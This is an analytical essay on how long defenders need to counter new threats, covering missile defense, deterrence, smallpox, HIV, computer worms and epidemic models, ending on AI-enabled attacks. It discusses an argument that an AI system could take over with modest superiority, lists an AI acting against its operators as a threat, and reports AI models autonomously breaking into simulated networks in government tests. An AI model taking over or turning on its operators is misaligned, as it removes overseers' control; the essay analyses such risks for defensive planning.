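Biddle's theory is about land battles between armies. Soldiers can take cover from a missile crew, but merchant sailors can't avoid a mine they don't know about, and Londoners could not see a V-2 coming. Tactics are the fastest countermeasure where they work, because nobody has to manufacture them, but they work best for trained people who know they are under attack.

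### Which cases are missing?

Seven cases are too few to give a typical lag, and choosing famous ones skews the sample. A weapon usually becomes famous by doing great harm before somebody finds an impressive answer to it. Few people remember the irritant shells of 1914, which needed no countermeasure. According to Auld, German flamethrowers were a great success in July 1915 but later proved disappointing because their range was short and soldiers could easily escape the flames. Including more of these failures would shorten the average lag.

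Other omissions make defenders look better. Auld writes that a gas mask protects a soldier completely if he uses it properly and in time, and that nothing protects him as reliably from shells and bullets. Artillery killed far more soldiers in the First World War than gas did, but it rarely appears on lists of countered weapons because nobody found a device that stopped it. The V-2 has no lag to average, but leaving it out would repeat the mistake of measuring how fast companies install patches by looking only at the patches they installed.

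All the defenders in the table also won their wars, and Britain was the main defender in five of the seven cases. Finkel's book is more balanced, since it includes the French in 1940 and the Soviet army in Afghanistan, neither of which recovered, but he chose his cases to explain how armies recover, not to count how often they do. A count would require listing every new weapon that entered a given war and following each one, including those that failed at once and those that defenders still hadn't countered when the war ended.

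## Which threats found no defense in time?

V-2 attacks on Britain lasted less than seven months, but the missiles that followed the V-2 have had no reliable countermeasure for almost seventy years. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defense since 1957, and nobody has shown that any of the resulting systems would be effective against a realistic ICBM attack. A treaty limited what the two superpowers could deploy from 1972 to 2002, though research continued. If a few decades is a fair deadline, the ICBM is a counterexample to the claim that a defense always becomes possible.

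### Why missiles are hard to stop

An ICBM launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. A defender could try to stop it in any of three phases.

| Phase | Duration | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The interceptor must already be nearby |
| Midcourse, while the warhead coasts through space | 20–30 minutes | Decoys |
| Terminal, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere | Less than a minute | Each base can protect only a small area |

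The only system now protecting the continental United States from ICBMs intercepts warheads in midcourse, as they coast through space. Its 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, destroy a warhead by crashing into it. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them.

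The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, under favorable conditions. When the tests included decoys, the decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to account for the difference.

Suppose that each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, as in the tests, and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Four interceptors would then destroy a warhead about 96 percent of the time. Against ten warheads, the system would use 40 of its 44 interceptors and still have a 34 percent chance of letting at least one through. If each missile also released nine decoys that the defender couldn't tell from warheads, the defender would face 100 objects with 44 interceptors, and seven or eight of the ten warheads would get through on average. The real result could be worse, because a design flaw would affect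 every interceptor.

Stopping 96 percent of attacks would be excellent against almost any weapon except a nuclear one. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed on their own, and the defenders stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the rest. The damage was minor because the warheads were conventional and the targets included sturdy air bases, whereas a single nuclear warhead could kill a million people in a large city.

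Attacking a missile during its boost phase avoids most of the decoy problem, but interceptors have to be within reach when the missile launches. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so most are out of range at any moment. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a national missile defense would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60 percent going to interceptors in space. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to engage ten missiles at once, and would have to replace each one about every five years because the thin air at that height drags it down.

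These interceptors would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile they could engage. The American Physical Society puts the cost of an additional ICBM at about $20 million, so the defender would spend roughly 3,700 times as much as the attacker. Even if the missile, warhead and silo together cost fifty times that $20 million, the defender would still spend 74 times as much. Cheaper rockets would not help much, since launches make up less than 5 percent of CBO's estimate for the interceptors.

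The attacker can also disrupt missile defenses or bypass them. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would create a cloud of charged gas hundreds of kilometers wide, and many radars could not track warheads behind it. Russia is developing weapons that avoid missile defenses, such as a nuclear-powered underwater drone.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defense against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 the general in charge of the program, now called Golden Dome, described narrower priorities, naming attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to connect existing equipment by 2028 and add newer technology by 2035. Flight tests of the space interceptors are due to begin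 in 2027. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the program's first large tests mainly covered software and the links between sensors and weapons.

The Pentagon estimates that the Golden Dome missile defense system will cost $185 billion over ten years, but Congress may not approve the latest funding request. A limited system could still be useful against a single accidental launch or a small attack. The Congressional Budget Office expects that Russia or China could overwhelm even a $1.2 trillion version with the missiles they already have.

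### Deterrence instead of defense

Since nobody could stop the missiles, governments tried to deter each other from launching them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that to deter an attack, a country must be able to strike back after suffering one, so it has to count the weapons that would survive rather than all the weapons it owns. He was disagreeing with the many people in the 1950s who thought that peace was secure as soon as both sides had nuclear weapons.

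The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the Americans had only ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter calculated that even if those bombers stood at ten different places in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving was around one in a million.

Survival is only one of the six hurdles he listed. A force must first operate safely and affordably through years of peace. After an attack, it must survive, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defenses and destroy its targets. If each of these five wartime steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, about a third of the force completes its mission. If only 10 percent survives the attack and the other four steps still succeed 80 percent of the time, the share falls to 4 percent.

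Wohlstetter probably exaggerated the immediate danger. By late 1961, American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs. But both countries built the kind of force he had called for. American submarines with nuclear missiles began patrolling in November 1960, and no enemy could expect to find and sink them all at once.

Deterrence also gave governments a reason to limit missile defense. A country that could shoot down the few enemy missiles left after its own first strike might be tempted to attack, and its rival would have good reason to build more missiles. The superpowers therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to stay largely undefended. The American Physical Society notes that missile defense gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

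Other agreements limited the missiles and warheads themselves, and the world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The United States and Russia each still have more than 5,000 warheads, and China has more than 600. The three presidents met in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps toward new limits.

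Deterrence can reasonably be called a defense against nuclear weapons, because a city that nobody attacks is as safe as one with a perfect shield, and no country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945. But unlike a vaccine or a gas mask, deterrence depends on the attacker. It works only while the attacker believes the threat, cares about the consequences and has control of its own weapons, and it protects nobody if it fails.

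The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence that the risk has been low. If the risk had been 1 percent every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war would still have been 46 percent. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

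Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. In the fall of 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man. In 2008 it concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who had killed himself a few days earlier. If a foreign state had sent the letters, the United States might have taken seven years to respond or struck the wrong country.

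Other attackers are easy to identify but don't fear retaliation enough to be deterred. The September 11 hijackers expected to die, and al-Qaeda's leaders went ahead although they had good reason to expect an American response.

### Smallpox in the Americas

Smallpox reached the Caribbean in late 1518 and Mexico in 1520, where the population had no immunity. Edward Jenner first tested vaccination in England in 1796. In 1804, a Spanish expedition brought the vaccine to Mexico, 284 years after smallpox arrived there. The expedition kept the vaccine alive on the voyage by passing it from one orphan boy to the next.

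A partial defense, *inoculation*, came somewhat earlier, but still two centuries too late for Mexico. Doctors deliberately infected people with material from a smallpox sore, which usually caused a milder illness. During a 1721 epidemic in Boston, about 2 percent of inoculated people died, compared with about 14 percent of those who caught smallpox naturally.

Even after vaccination existed, it did not reach everyone. In 1832 the US Congress paid to vaccinate Native Americans, but the government left out the Mandan and their neighbors on the upper Missouri River. Five years later, smallpox killed all but about 150 of the perhaps 2,000 Mandan.

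Nobody knows exactly how many people died in the Americas after 1492, because nobody had counted the population. Estimates of the population in that year range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492*, combined regional estimates to get a figure of about 60 million, and estimated that the population had fallen by about 90 percent by 1600.

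Historians used to attribute nearly all of this loss to disease, but many now give more weight to war, enslavement, forced labor, displacement and hunger. *Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2015) makes this case for North America. The population decline on Hispaniola also supports it. The island probably had hundreds of thousands of inhabitants in 1492, but a Spanish count in 1514, four years before smallpox arrived, recorded only about 26,000.

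Smallpox's death rate also suggests that it was not the only cause of the population decline. It kills roughly 30 percent of the unvaccinated people who catch it. Even if everyone had caught it, a population that then grew by 1 percent a year would have recovered in about 36 years. A 90 percent decline would take six or seven such epidemics with no recovery between them. Mexico did have other severe epidemics, including two in 1545 and 1576 whose cause is still uncertain. Forced labor and hunger made people more likely to die of disease and kept survivors from raising enough children to replace the dead. A smallpox vaccine in 1520 would have saved a great many people but would not have prevented the whole catastrophe.

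### How could so few conquer so many?

The Mexica, or Aztec, capital of Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, about a year after smallpox reached Mexico. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, cites this conquest in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argues that small groups have occasionally conquered large regions within a few years with only somewhat better technology and strategic skill than their opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in Peru with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, often with little more than a thousand men. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might not need overwhelming superiority to take over either.

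One objection is that the conquerors were not so few. About 900 Spaniards besieged Tenochtitlan alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other states that wanted to be rid of the Mexica. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), counts disunity among native peoples as one of the Spaniards' two great advantages. Kokotajlo can answer that gaining such allies was part of the Spaniards' skill. But their success still depended on existing divisions, and a more united opponent would have been much harder to defeat.

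Disease is the other main factor in Restall's account of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the Mexica ruler who had taken over as his people drove the Spaniards out of the capital in 1520. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons were finishing a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived. The Portuguese had no such help in Asia, so their conquests there are Kokotajlo's best evidence that a small force can win without an epidemic. But they mostly took ports they could supply by sea, and conquered no large inland empire.

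Kokotajlo's examples are all successful conquests. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four are known to have returned to Spanish territory. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are sometimes possible, so failures like Narváez's don't refute him, but they make a conquest like Cortés's look less likely.

The Mexica and the Incas both found countermeasures against the Spanish. The Mexica set sharpened stakes underwater to trap Spanish boats. In 1536 Inca forces destroyed several Spanish columns by rolling boulders onto them in narrow mountain passes, and at Ollantaytambo they flooded a plain to hinder the Spaniards' horses. By then Pizarro had killed the Inca emperor and occupied the capital, and thousands of local allies were fighting on his side. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, but it never recovered the empire. The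 Incas took about four years to devise effective tactics, far less than the wait for a vaccine but still too long to save the empire.

### Partial defenses against HIV

In June 1981 American health officials reported a rare pneumonia in five young men in Los Angeles, the first published account of what became known as AIDS. French researchers isolated the virus, HIV, in 1983. The next year the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. There is still no effective vaccine, but other countermeasures now exist.

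| Year | Countermeasure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Blood test | Nearly ended infection through transfusions in rich countries |
| 1987 | AZT, the first drug | Delayed death, often only by months |
| 1994 | AZT during pregnancy and birth | Cut transmission from mother to child by about two thirds |
| 1996 | Combinations of drugs | AIDS deaths in the US fell 47 percent the next year |
| 2012 | Daily preventive pill | Highly effective for people who take it regularly |
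| 2025 | Preventive injection every six months | No infections among 2,134 women in one trial |

The years given for AZT, the first HIV drug, and for the preventive pill and six-month injection are when each was approved in the United States. An earlier preventive injection, approved in 2021, has to be repeated every two months. In the trial of the six-month injection, 55 of the 3,204 women assigned to daily pills became infected, mainly because few took them consistently. The injection protects people who would find it hard to take a pill every day.

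An HIV vaccine has been much harder to make. HIV mutates quickly and inserts its genes into the DNA of immune cells, where it can stay hidden for years. Almost nobody gets rid of the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. In 2009, the most promising vaccine trial, in Thailand, found a 31 percent lower risk of infection. A South African trial of a similar vaccine stopped in 2020 because the vaccine showed no benefit.

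About 44 million people had died of AIDS-related illnesses by the end of 2024, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations program on HIV. Its estimate at the end of 1996 was 6.4 million. UNAIDS has since revised its methods, but these figures suggest that around 85 percent of the deaths came after 1996, by which time an effective treatment existed. At first the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, which most people in Africa could not afford. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year. Even so, treatment did not reach half of the people living with HIV until about 2016.

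People whose treatment fully suppresses HIV don't pass it on through sex, which partly makes up for the lack of a vaccine. New infections fell from about 3.4 million in 1996 to 1.3 million in 2024. But patients need the drugs for life, so this defense depends on continued funding.

### What can replace a missing defense?

People who have no defense against a threat can still deter an attacker, prohibit the weapon, avoid exposure or absorb the loss.

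| Substitute | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | An identifiable attacker who fears retaliation, and forces that survive the attack |
| Prohibition | Something inspectors can find and count, and states that gain from shared restraint |
| Avoidance | Knowledge of how the threat reaches people, and an affordable way to stay clear of it |
| Absorbing the loss | Losses small or slow enough to replace |

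Prohibition has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. One reason is that plants for making plutonium and highly enriched uranium are large and hard to hide. Biological weapons programs are easier to hide, because a laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria can look much like one that makes vaccines. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding a program that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

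Avoiding exposure helped against HIV long before there were good drugs, but people first had to know how the virus spread. In the early 1990s Thailand began requiring condoms in all brothels, and annual new infections fell from about 143,000 in 1991 to 19,000 in 2003. Since 1987, Brazil has generally avoided contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon, partly because ordinary infections could kill many of them. This policy protects them only if miners and loggers also stay away.

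In the late eighteenth century smallpox killed perhaps 400,000 Europeans a year, yet Europe's population kept growing. Most adults had survived the disease as children and were immune, so they could nurse the sick, bring in the harvest and have more children. When smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, adults and children fell ill together. Mexica survivors later recalled that many victims starved because nobody was well enough to feed them.

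## How long a defense lag can be survived?

How long a defender can wait for a countermeasure depends on how much loss it can survive and how quickly its losses grow. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two combine.

### Steady harm and growing harm

Suppose an attack destroys a steady 100 computers a day, and a country can lose 100,000 before it can no longer recover. The country can then survive a defense lag of 1,000 days. In general, if an attack destroys a steady h computers a day and the country can lose R, the longest lag it can survive is R/h days.

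Now suppose the attack spreads. The harm starts at h a day and grows continuously at a rate r, which is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in days. Over L days the loss is

(h/r)(e^(rL) − 1)

where e is about 2.718. Setting this loss equal to R and solving for L gives the survivable lag:

L = (1/r) ln(1 + rR/h)

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, the power of e that produces a given number. If the harm doubles every five days, r is about 0.139 and the survivable lag is about 36 days instead of 1,000. Half the losses come in the last five of those days, so on day 30 the country still has more than half its reserve and its leaders may feel fairly safe.

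Bartlett (1978) used this formula in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* to calculate how long a mineral would last if people consumed more of it every year. He called the result the "exponential expiration time" and saw little evidence that political or business leaders knew the formula.

### Is it better to add reserve or to slow the growth?

| Change to the example | Survivable lag |
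|---|---|
| None (harm doubles every 5 days) | 36 days |
| Twice the reserve | 41 days |
| Half the starting harm | 41 days |
| Harm doubles every 10 days | 61 days |
| Harm doubles every 3 days | 24 days |

Doubling the reserve adds only about five days, because the attack uses up the extra computers in one more doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time to ten days adds about 26 days. To gain as much time by enlarging the reserve alone, the country would need about 36 times as many spare computers.

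Enlarging the reserve sometimes adds more time than slowing the growth of harm. If the reserve is so small that it runs out before the harm has grown much, the growth rate hardly matters. With a reserve of only 300 computers, the survivable lag is 2.5 days. Doubling the reserve adds almost two days, while making the harm take twice as long to double adds about five hours. The two changes add the same amount of time when the reserve would last about 5.8 doubling times at the starting rate of harm. With a larger reserve, slowing growth adds more.

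Hospitals faced this problem in March 2020. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments restricted daily life. They point out that at that rate, even doubling a country's hospital capacity would give it only three more days before hospitals filled. Hospitals are limited by how many patients they can treat at once rather than by the total losses they can absorb, but the arithmetic is nearly the same.

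The British government's scientific advisers had been assuming a doubling time of five to six days. In the example, a country that plans for a five-day doubling time when the true figure is three days expects to have 36 days but gets 24. Pellis and colleagues also found that restrictions took at least nine days to show up in the case numbers, because people fall ill some days after infection and go to the hospital later still. Cases can grow eightfold in that time, so a government that waits until its hospitals are a quarter full has probably waited too long.

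### Head starts and partial defenses

A head start helps only if defenders use it to work on the defense, so that less work remains when attackers get the capability. If a defense takes 90 days to build and deploy, a country with a survivable lag of 36 days needs a head start of at least 54 days. If the country can lengthen the doubling time to ten days, the head start it needs falls to 29 days.

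A partial defense lowers r without stopping the attack, and diseases show how much this can help. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) gives the doubling time as roughly 0.693 times the generation time (the average time between one infection and the next), divided by one less than the reproduction number. The table applies this formula to a disease with a five-day generation time, keeping the example's starting harm of 100 a day and reserve of 100,000.

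| Reproduction number | Approximate doubling time | Survivable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 days | 27 days |
| 1.5 | 7 days | 46 days |
| 1.1 | 35 days | 152 days |
| 1 | No growth | 1,000 days |
| 0.9 | Harm shrinks | No limit |

The last small reductions in the reproduction number gain the most time. At 0.9, total harm never exceeds about 5,000, however long the countermeasure takes. A measure that leaves the number just above 1 may still gain months, though it can look like a failure because cases keep rising. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanics of Pandemics* that measures which leave the number above 1 mainly postpone the wave, which still helps if a vaccine is on the way.

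The combined effect of partial defenses is hard to estimate. Contreras and colleagues warn that measures often overlap. When schools close, for example, many parents stay home with their children, so an order to work from home changes less than it otherwise would. This is a problem for Buterin's estimate that filters, tests and stronger immunity would together cut transmission 18-fold, because he multiplied the three effects. Other measures strengthen each other. Testing, for example, is more effective when infected people then isolate.

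How people apply a measure also matters. Halving attendance at every event can cut infections to a quarter, because half as many infected people meet half as many others. Closing half the events and leaving the rest full only halves infections.

*Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) compares several partial defenses against computer worms. One defense limits how fast a computer can contact new addresses. At best, a worm spreads half as fast if half of all computers have this limit, and a tenth as fast if 90 percent do. A tenfold slowdown would lengthen the example's survivable lag from 36 days to about 195. Against a worm like SQL Slammer, it would extend ten minutes to less than two hours.

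Another defense shuffles the layout of each computer's memory, so attackers have to guess the location they need. In the simulations, each guess had a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. Because this protection is in place before a worm appears, it can slow the worm until defenders produce a filter that recognizes it. Brumley and colleagues found that the two defenses together could work even against worms that start with a list of vulnerable computers.

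### Will an attack come during the exposure?

A defender who is unprepared for half a year may simply be lucky. Suppose attacks come independently of one another, at an average rate of a per year. The chance of at least one attack during an exposure of T years is

1 − e^(−aT)

If attacks come once every ten years on average, a is 0.1. For an exposure of half a year, T is 0.5 and the chance of being attacked is about 5 percent. When the chance is this small, halving the exposure roughly halves the chance. But a country that goes through ten half-year exposures has a 39 percent chance of being attacked during at least one of them.

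An attack near the end of the exposure does less damage because the countermeasure is almost ready. If the survivable lag is 36 days, the country can recover from an attack in the last 36 days of the half year. Only an attack in the first 146 days would be fatal, and the chance of one is 3.9 percent. Slowing the doubling time to ten days lowers that chance to 3.3 percent. A survivable lag longer than the exposure would reduce it to zero.

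The assumption that attacks come independently is doubtful when attackers know what the defenders are doing. A group with a secret method has good reason to use it before the patch comes out, as in Axelrod and Iliev's model. The risk during a known exposure may then be much higher than the ten-year average.

### How fast does a defense have to react?

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours. Their owners took 16 days to fix most of them. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) therefore simulated two kinds of automatic defense that block a worm's messages without repairing anything. It counted a worm as contained if, in at least 95 percent of the runs, the worm infected no more than 1 percent of vulnerable computers within a day.

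The first kind, a *blacklist*, blocks every message from computers it has identified as infected. It contained Code Red if it reacted to each infection within 20 minutes. The second kind, a *content filter*, recognizes the worm's data and blocks it from any sender. It contained Code Red if it reacted within two hours. Both results assume that every computer on the internet takes part.

The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's speed. Each infected computer tried about ten random addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable computers among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, each infected computer found a new victim about every 20 minutes. A blacklist that blocks infected computers faster than this stops the average one before it infects another. Brumley and colleagues derive the same rule for worms in general and put the limit for Slammer at about ten seconds.

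Fraser and colleagues found a similar threshold for diseases. Isolating patients works like a blacklist, since it stops infected people one at a time. Even if health workers isolate everyone as soon as symptoms appear, the outbreak ends only if the average patient has infected fewer than one other person by then, so the reproduction number times the share of infections that come from people without symptoms has to be below 1. The last column gives the highest reproduction number that meets this condition.

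| Disease | Estimated reproduction number | Share of infections from people without symptoms | Highest number that isolation could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Under 11% | At least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | At least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | 80–100% | 1–1.25 |

The upper limit for influenza comes from an outbreak in a boarding school, so it is probably far too high for a whole country. But imperfect isolation can fail even against a much less contagious strain. If the reproduction number is 2 and people without symptoms cause 40 percent of infections, perfect isolation of patients with symptoms would lower the number to 0.8. Isolating only three quarters of those patients would lower it to 1.1, and the outbreak would keep growing.

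Delays in isolating people have the same effect as symptoms that appear late. In Hong Kong, SARS patients often reached the hospital two or more days after they fell ill. They seem to have been most infectious five to ten days after their first symptoms, so hospitals still had time to isolate them. People with influenza infect others about three days after their own infection on average, and a two-day delay would use up most of that time. Fraser and colleagues conclude that SARS was the easiest to contain of the four diseases they compared, and that influenza would be very hard to contain even with widespread quarantine.

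With a blacklist or isolation, a larger reserve can't make up for a reaction that is too slow. In the simulations of Moore and colleagues, any blacklist that took longer than 20 minutes to react eventually let Code Red reach every vulnerable computer. A content filter ends the spread whenever it arrives, like a vaccine given to everyone at once, so what matters is how much damage the worm has already done, as in the formula for the survivable lag. A filter that took four hours instead of two would have let the worm infect more than half of the vulnerable computers in an average run.

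Faster worms leave defenders much less time. Against a worm that tries 100 addresses a second, defenders have three minutes to respond with a blacklist, or 18 with a filter, if they are to limit infections to 10 percent. At 1,000 addresses a second, they have two minutes with a filter.

The share of routes that filters cover can matter even more than how fast they react. If the 100 largest networks installed filters, they would cover about 99 percent of the routes between vulnerable computers. A worm trying 100 addresses a second would still infect at least 18 percent of those computers, no matter how fast the filters reacted. Through the 1 percent of routes left open, the number of infected computers could keep doubling about 11 times a day.

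Slow information also delays the response. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* compares two ways of counting cases in a simulated epidemic where a government adjusts its restrictions to the latest count. When the count was two days old instead of 14, there were 80 percent fewer cases, and the restrictions were slightly milder on average. In a similar model, *The tipping effect of delayed interventions on the evolution of COVID-19 incidence* (2021) finds that successive waves shrink if the delay is shorter than about eight days and grow if it is longer.

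### Where the simple model fails

The formula uses a single lag, but defenders' lags differ, and the average can be survivable even when some defenders fail. Suppose half of a group of countries take 20 days to deploy a defense and half take 50. Their average of 35 days is just within the survivable lag of 36. The fast countries lose about 11,000 computers each, but the slow ones pass their limit of 100,000 two weeks before they finish deploying the defense. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* describes an extreme case, in which a few flaws with unusually long delays attract so many attacks that the average number of attacks per flaw becomes infinite.

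Chance also affects how far a worm spreads, especially early on. Four hours after release, the simulated Code Red worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable computers on average, but in an unlucky run it could have infected 80 percent. Moore and colleagues advise against designing a defense for the average case because such a defense would regularly fail.

Real attacks also run out of targets. Bartlett assumed that consumption would grow at a constant rate until the resource was gone, and the formula assumes the same of harm. But a worm slows down once most vulnerable computers are infected, and an epidemic slows down as people become immune. If only 80,000 computers are vulnerable, a country that can withstand the loss of 100,000 will survive any lag. The formula is therefore too pessimistic when the reserve is close to the largest possible loss. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation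 under dynamic conditions* (2025) finds that the cost of an epidemic always rises with delay, but more slowly once the delay is long enough for the first wave to peak. By then, much of the harm that a quick response could have prevented has already happened, as it had when most of the 2009 influenza vaccine arrived.

A country can also refill its reserve. If it makes 100 computers a day, it could survive the steady attack forever, but when the harm doubles every five days, the same production adds only about six hours to the lag it can survive.

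The model treats the attacker's speed as fixed, but attackers adapt. Brumley and colleagues designed a worm to defeat memory shuffling. It kept guessing until it got in, instead of moving on after a wrong guess, and shuffling no longer controlled its spread. Blocking any sender after ten failed attempts restored control in the simulation. Pathogens also adapt, though without any plan. The Omicron variant of the coronavirus largely evaded the antibodies that people had from vaccines or earlier infections.

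Records of past attacks can mislead defenders for the same reason. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) criticizes testing a patching policy by replaying old attacks, because this method assumes attackers would have chosen the same targets whatever the defenders had patched. A policy that would have stopped last year's attacks may only divert this year's attacks to other targets.

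In the model, speeding up both sides equally doesn't change whether the defenders survive, because the lag they can survive and the time they need shrink by the same factor. But *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that an equal speedup can raise the rate of successful attacks on software. And some things, such as the factories that replace lost computers, may not speed up at all.

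Chain failures make the reserve smaller than it looks. The model counts every computer as equally important, but some matter far more, like the servers Maersk needed to rebuild its network. If the country in the example would collapse after losing 5,000 key computers, and the attack hit those first, its survivable lag would be 15 days instead of 36. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* models a company whose systems trust one another, so a break-in at one can spread to the rest. It recommends weakening those links as well as repairing faster. A reserve that can't reach the fight in time, like much of France's in 1940, is also less useful than its size suggests.

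Finally, the attack may harm the people and equipment needed for the response. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) note in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that contact tracing can contain an outbreak when cases are few but may become useless once there are more than tracers can handle. In the model in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, an overloaded repair team also gets worse at deciding which flaws to fix first.

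Suppose the defenders in the example slow down in proportion to their losses, so that a country that has lost half of its reserve works at half speed. By day 36, when the reserve runs out, they have done only 29 days of full-speed work, so they would never finish a defense that needs 30. Under the steady attack the drop is larger, from 1,000 days of full-speed work to 500, because the country spends so much of that time badly weakened.

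## What lag could be survived against AI-enabled attacks?

A capable AI model could help people break into computers or make a dangerous pathogen, or it could act against the people who run it. Defenders would have very different amounts of time to respond in each case. The ranges in the table are rough, and some are mostly guesswork.

| | Theft and disruption of computers | Failure of shared infrastructure | Engineered pathogen | AI acting against its operators |
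|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 3–7 months | 3–7 months | 3–7 months (guess) | None to a few months (guess) |
| Time to deploy a defense | 6 weeks to several years | Months to years (guess) | 100–230 days to authorize a vaccine, then a year or more to distribute it | Seconds if it is ready beforehand, otherwise unknown |
| Growth of harm | Doubles every 5–13 months (guess) | Mostly immediate | Doubles every 3–10 days | Hours to years (guess) |
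| Reserve | Backups, cash, insurance | Stored fuel, food and water | Hospital beds, masks, the ability to stay home | People and equipment that can work without the AI |
| Survivable lag | 16–43 months (guess) | Days to a few weeks (guess) | 7 weeks to 5 months (guess) | Hours to years (guess) |

The first three head starts apply only if attackers have to wait for a model they can download, and that wait is getting shorter. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, downloadable models used to trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months and now trail by four to seven.

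### How fast did attack ability grow in 2026?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network in every run that finished, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

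| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first three results are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports the other three.

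AISI had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks but left none into Zero Energy. That network took five months to build, and AISI expected it to last much longer. The two Astra models found their own way in, partly by running experiments and building tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

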